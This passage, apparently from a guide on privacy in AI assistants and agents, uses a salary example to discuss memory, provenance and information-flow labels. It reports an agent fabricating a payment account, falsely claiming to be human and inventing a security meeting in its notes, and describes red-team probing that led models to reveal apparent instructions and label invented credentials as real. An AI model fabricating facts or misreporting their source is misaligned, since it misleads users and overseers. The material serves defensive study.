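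Even those rates may be optimistic for the language models, because artificial records may state religion or health more clearly than real ones do, as Vats and colleagues note. None of these tests counted accidental disclosures by a working assistant, so the claim that filters stop most of them is plausible but unmeasured. De Bourcy and colleagues advise extra caution in human resources, where both kinds of error have serious consequences, and recommend keeping a route to human review. At Tom's company, the reviewer would have to be someone allowed to see the salaries.

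The company can test its filter with invented employees. Payroll staff could add 200 of them to a test copy of the system, with made-up salaries, diagnoses and disciplinary records, and switch off the permission checks so that only the filter can block an answer. They could then ask ordinary questions from Tom's account and count how many confidential details the answers reveal. Asking the same questions from Erik's account, about employees assigned to him, would show how often the filter blocks answers that a manager is entitled to see.

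## Agents with tools and memory: establishing where a fact came from

Erik now asks the assistant to answer the unread emails in his inbox. It has to open each email, look up what the sender wants to know, write a reply and send it. Researchers call a model that uses software tools over many steps an agent. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations.

In the earlier examples, the person who asked a question also received the answer, so one permission check covered both. When Erik's agent replies to Tom, it searches with Erik's permissions, but Tom gets the result. An agent also reads a lot of its own earlier output. Errors can carry over between turns of one conversation, but a fabricated fact saved in an agent's notes can remain there for months, and the agent may later treat it as a source.

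### The AI Fiesta case

*When AI memory, simulation and provenance collide* (Arjun, 2026) describes tests of AI Fiesta, an application that shows several companies' models answering the same question side by side. Arjun, a cybersecurity engineer, ran the tests from a paid personal account. A longer version, *When an AI Cannot Tell a Leak from a Hallucination*, gives the full sequence of events.

Arjun first asked the models about their configuration, and one displayed what looked like internal instructions, including a rule against revealing them. Arjun then asked them to search a document store, using generic names for files that might contain passwords. Several models said they had no access to files. Another warned that its result would be hypothetical, then produced a file path, database login details, the label "CRITICAL FINDING" and "200 OK", the code web servers send when a request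 succeeds.

A later answer, from a model labelled Gemini, contained true information about Arjun, including past work with ThreatLabz, the research group of the security company Zscaler. An invented Zscaler access key then no longer looked like a random placeholder, because it appeared beside facts that Arjun knew were true.

Arjun kept asking about whatever the models had mentioned, moving from a database to a table, then to incident records, log files and internal network addresses. The models were extending their own earlier answers, which made the imaginary system more detailed and coherent.

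Finally, Arjun asked which items were real. One model labelled several of them "REAL", including the apparent Zscaler key, and attributed them to named files in the document store. Another model called the same kinds of values synthetic. When Arjun asked for the complete contents of the files, a later response retracted the claim, saying that the values were simulated and the files did not exist in its available context.

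The case is good evidence that the application mixed real account details with realistic credentials and gave contradictory explanations of where the credentials came from. It doesn't show that anyone had broken into Zscaler's systems or that any credential worked, because Arjun didn't test them. The account details were Arjun's own, so showing them to Arjun disclosed nothing to an outsider.

The case also doesn't prove that the models invented every value. Invention is much more likely, since several models reported having no file access, but the retraction is no better evidence than the claim it replaced. Zscaler could check whether the values belonged to it, but even if none did, that wouldn't show whether a model had made them up or embellished a real document. AI Fiesta's logs could show which happened, but Arjun had received no substantive reply from a person there when preparing the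 evidence.

Apart from causing false alarms, this confusion can lead a security team that has seen many invented leaks to ignore a real one.

### Why asking the model doesn't help

When a model writes "I found this in payroll", it generates that sentence the same way it generates the salary, by predicting likely text. The sentence is probably true if the lookup took place, because the result is then in the context. But the model can also write it without a lookup, because people often name a source after giving a figure. If asked whether it is sure, the model generates its answer the same way. Asking a second model adds little if it has only the same conversation to check against.

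An agent can also act on facts it has fabricated. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, now an old model, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Customers paid through Venmo, and for a time the agent told them to send money to an account it had made up.

After the same agent claimed to be a person who would deliver products in a blue blazer, it recorded in its own notes a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened. According to the notes, the staff had told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. The agent then gave this explanation to real employees. Anyone who had checked the explanation against the notes would have found support for it.

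### How memory turns a guess into a fact

Suppose in March the agent has only Maria's pay band and writes in its notes that she "probably earns about €60,000". Software that condenses the notes may shorten this to "Maria earns €60,000". In June, the agent puts the figure in a report, where it passes a support check that accepts memory as evidence.

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) found this kind of rewriting in two memory products, mem0 and LangMem. In small constructed tests, both turned a casual remark that Alice had been promoted to administrator into a flat statement of fact every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did.

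Kwon then gave five models false notes about Alice's access rights and had them decide on her requests. When the note stated flatly that she was an administrator, all five wrongly granted 81% of the requests. The rate was the same when the note falsely named a "system of record" as its source. When the note described her as "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models granted none, and the other three granted between 24% and 40%.

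The models responded far more to confident wording than to the stated source, so a company can't solve the problem just by writing the source beside each note. Kwon also found that marking notes as unverified worked unreliably, and that telling the models to distrust the notes made the models refer every request to a person, even when the note was correct. Giving the models a correct staff directory to compare with the note worked much better. The three models tested this way wrongly granted no requests and still approved the legitimate ones.

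Notes that were true when written can cause the same harm when they go out of date. In one test, Alice had been an administrator but lost the role in a session the memory never recorded. The agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. Similarly, if Erik moves to another department, a note that he manages Maria could remain in memory after he loses the right to see her salary.

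Memory provenance laundering is rewriting that makes an outside statement look like the user's own history or a confirmed procedure (*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, 2026). According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), software has to keep the source when it writes a memory, because checking the wording later can't recover the source.

An agent also has to keep the record of a fact's source when the fact passes from one tool to another. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a false claim about a company's database. A memory system that gave little weight to web sources rejected the claim when it came directly from the web, but accepted it every time it came through a trusted tool. When the claim kept its web label, the system rejected it again. The same rule also led the system to reject a true correction from a low-trust source, so a company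 needs a way for a person to confirm such corrections.

### Records the model cannot write

Arjun proposes that "Provenance must belong to the platform", meaning that the software around the model records where each fact came from and the model can't change the record.

The retriever starts the record of a fact's source by attaching an identifier to every chunk it returns, such as PAY-4471-2026 for Maria's letter, along with the time and the user whose permissions it applied. The model must cite that identifier, and software checks that the retriever returned the chunk for this request. This catches citations to invented files but not a wrong salary cited to a real identifier, so a second check is needed to confirm that the chunk supports the answer.

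Software also logs every tool call and its result. If the agent writes that it checked payroll this morning, the application can check the log for that call. The log should store the payroll record's identifier rather than the salary, or Tom could find the salary there too.

If a tool returns simulated data, the application has to mark it as simulated on the screen and in storage. A warning written by the model isn't enough, because a later step may drop it, as happened in Arjun's test. With a permanent mark, a salary from a practice copy of the payroll system can't later be mistaken for a real one.

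An agent's memories also need a record of where they came from. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records which agent created each note, how it reached the store, how much the system trusted that agent at the time, and every later change. For Maria's salary, the software would also need the original document's identifier and a list of who may read that document.

Before the agent takes any action, software compares the account numbers, addresses and employee numbers in its request with a system of record. In the Vend shop, it would have compared the payment account the agent gave with the one the shop had registered. Even simpler, the software could insert the registered account itself.

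Checking a fact against a separate record is necessary even when the provenance record is perfect. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an agent that stores an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If an attacker put their own bank account number on the invoice, the provenance record correctly shows that the number came from the invoice. Only a check against a list of suppliers' accounts shows that the money would go to the wrong place.

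### Secrets the model never reads

An agent often has to send or use a secret that the model doesn't need to see. If Erik asks it to send Maria her pay letter, the software can store the letter and give the model only a reference, such as #letter_1. The model writes an instruction to send #letter_1 to Maria, and the software inserts the letter when it carries out the instruction. The software can handle a password the same way, filling it in at login.

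A model that has never read a password can't repeat it or leave traces of it in anything it writes. The software also has to hide results from the model that might contain the password, such as an error message after a failed login.

References also prevent the model from calculating a rise from a false salary, which can happen with the aliases that Almohaimeed and colleagues use. With a reference, the model calls a calculator to add 4% to #salary_1, and the calculator uses the real salary of €58,000.

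References are less useful when the agent's next step depends on the secret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a separate model with no tools can read the hidden text and answer a restricted question, such as a yes-or-no question about whether Maria earns less than the middle of her band. A few such answers can still reveal her exact salary, as Tom's yes-or-no questions could, so the software has to limit how many questions the agent can ask.

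### Whether agents share only what a task needs

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a good model can judge for itself what to put in an email. The test used ten invented people. The model's memory held an average of 147 personal details about each person, such as income and health conditions, and each person had about 45 tasks, such as applying to a loan officer for a bank loan. The same detail could be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another.

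The researchers had GPT-5 label each detail from the viewpoints of people who care about privacy a great deal, moderately or hardly at all. They scored only the cases where all three viewpoints agreed. Each model wrote five messages per task, and another model checked what the messages revealed.

| Model | Details revealed in at least one wrong task | Necessary details shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
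| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The middle column does not give the chance that a single message leaks. It counts a detail as revealed if it slipped out once in all the messages where it didn't belong. If a detail has a chance p of slipping out each time, the chance of at least one leak in n messages is

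1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message independently has a 1% chance of revealing a confidential detail, the chance of at least one leak in 40 messages is about 33%. GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the details after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% with five runs of each task. An agent that seems safe in a short trial can therefore reveal a lot over a year of use. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it was graded against its own labels.

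The models were better at choosing the right subject than the right details. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the necessary financial details but also 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Instructions to protect privacy didn't solve this, because models tended to share everything or nothing.

Other tests have the model use tools. PrivacyLens supplies the history of a task and scores one final action, such as sending an email. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which describes a privacy system of the same name, reviewed 91 cases that PrivacyLens had scored as failures by that system and judged only 47 to be real failures by the agent. The system's developers had an interest in that result, but it is a reason to be careful with PrivacyLens scores. Their own test makes the agent find, keep, combine and send information over several tasks.

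AgentDAM tests whether agents that use websites reveal sensitive information only when a task requires it. *GapLeak* (November 2026), a related study of six models, found that telling agents to use as little data as possible only partly reduced disclosure, and that agents given this instruction completed fewer tasks. The agents could still access the more sensitive sources.

The models in the CIMemories table are old, but newer ones still leak. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 agents in October, including ones built on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and found "pervasive" leaks. The researchers kept only test cases in which another agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked, so the results don't measure how often agents leak in ordinary use. Agents broke broad rules about how to use data more often than rules about explicitly sensitive categories. So an agent might protect Maria's diagnosis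 but still pass on a salary it had looked up for another purpose.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) points out that search queries, instructions to tools and messages between agents can carry private data, as well as final messages. If Erik's agent searches the web for "Maria Lindqvist €58,000 market salary", it has disclosed her pay before it writes to anyone.

### Labels that follow the data

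Since the model can't be relied on to judge, software can track who may read each piece of information. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches a label to everything the agent reads. For confidentiality, the label can be a list of permitted readers. If the agent writes a text y after reading x₁ and x₂, then

readers(y) = readers(x₁) ∩ readers(x₂)

so only people who may read both sources may read the result. Before the agent sends y to a set of recipients R, the software checks that

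R ⊆ readers(y)

which means that every recipient is on the list.

Suppose Tom has emailed Erik to ask how much the newest team member earns. The agent reads Tom's email, which Tom and Erik may read, and Maria's pay letter, which Maria, Erik and the payroll staff may read. It drafts the reply, "Maria earns €58,000." Only Erik may read both documents, so the software must not let the agent send the draft to Tom. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a similar example, in which an agent nearly sends unpublished sales figures to a curious colleague.

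The permission check before the search doesn't stop this email, because Erik is allowed to read the letter. The support check passes it because the salary is correct. A filter on finished text might catch it, but only if it tests Tom's rights rather than Erik's. The check at the moment of sending should stop it, however the agent words the reply. "A little under sixty thousand" has the same label as "€58,000", and so does a newsletter written with the letter in the context.

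An agent that never opened the letter might still guess €58,000 from the pay band. Tom may read the pay bands, so the label on the guess allows him to receive it. But if the software compares the guess with payroll and approves it, the email now depends on the payroll record too. The software should therefore also apply that record's list of readers to the email before checking the recipient.

| Draft email | Comparison with payroll | Recipient check |
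|---|---|---|
| €58,000 from the letter, to Tom | Passes | Stops it |
| €58,000 guessed from the pay band, to Tom | Passes and adds payroll's readers | Stops it |
| €51,000 invented, to payroll staff | Stops it | Would pass |
| €58,000 from the letter, to an invented address | Passes | Stops it |

The company has to choose its sending rule carefully. Microsoft's sample rule for chat messages, which is aimed at attackers, lets the agent send confidential text to people outside the list if it decided to do so in a "trusted" context, meaning one free of text that an attacker could have written. If the company counts emails from its own staff as trusted, the rule would let the agent send Maria's salary to Tom. For salaries, the recipient check should apply every time.

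When a check fails, the software can block the email or ask Erik to approve it. Blocking is safer if the email contains Maria's salary, because Erik's permission to see it doesn't allow him to share it.

Labels also have limits. If the whole company can open the folder that holds the letter, the letter's list of readers includes Tom. Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers the direct movement of data but not what people can infer from an agent's actions. If Erik tells the agent to book a pay review with everyone below the middle of their band, a colleague who sees Maria's calendar learns something about her salary.

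### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues measured the loss in task completion on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks. The table shows the percentage that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
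| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Adding checks to the ordinary agent cut average task completion across the four areas from 84% to 42%. FIDES raised it to 50% by keeping untrusted text behind references until the agent needed it. But the checks stopped every real attack in the benchmark, while 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without them.

GPT-4o is old, and stronger models use references better, but label checks still reduce the share of tasks that agents complete. In August 2026, Girrens and Wang reported that their agent completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. On a version in which agents reuse earlier results, the figures were 62.5% and 35.3%. Their system keeps labels on stored results, so the same restrictions apply when an agent uses a saved secret later.

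These figures probably overstate the loss from protecting Maria's salary. Both systems also check whether untrusted text could influence an important action, and Girrens and Wang attribute most of their loss to that check. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is the behaviour an attacker would exploit. Neither study measured the loss from the recipient check alone.

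The comparison with an unchecked agent is also a little unfair, because many companies already require a person to approve every important action. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted the tasks that agents based on o3-mini could finish without approval. The ordinary agent finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and a new design in which the agent is told about the labels and rules in advance finished 59.1%. Erik is also more likely to read approval requests if he gets fewer of them. The researchers warn, however, that labels don't protect against hallucinations, so salaries in emails still need to be checked against payroll.

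Microsoft announced FIDES as part of its Agent Framework in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent, also has experimental support for FIDES, but it doesn't yet cover every tool. A company whose payroll tool doesn't supply labels would have to write the rules for labelling the tool's results.
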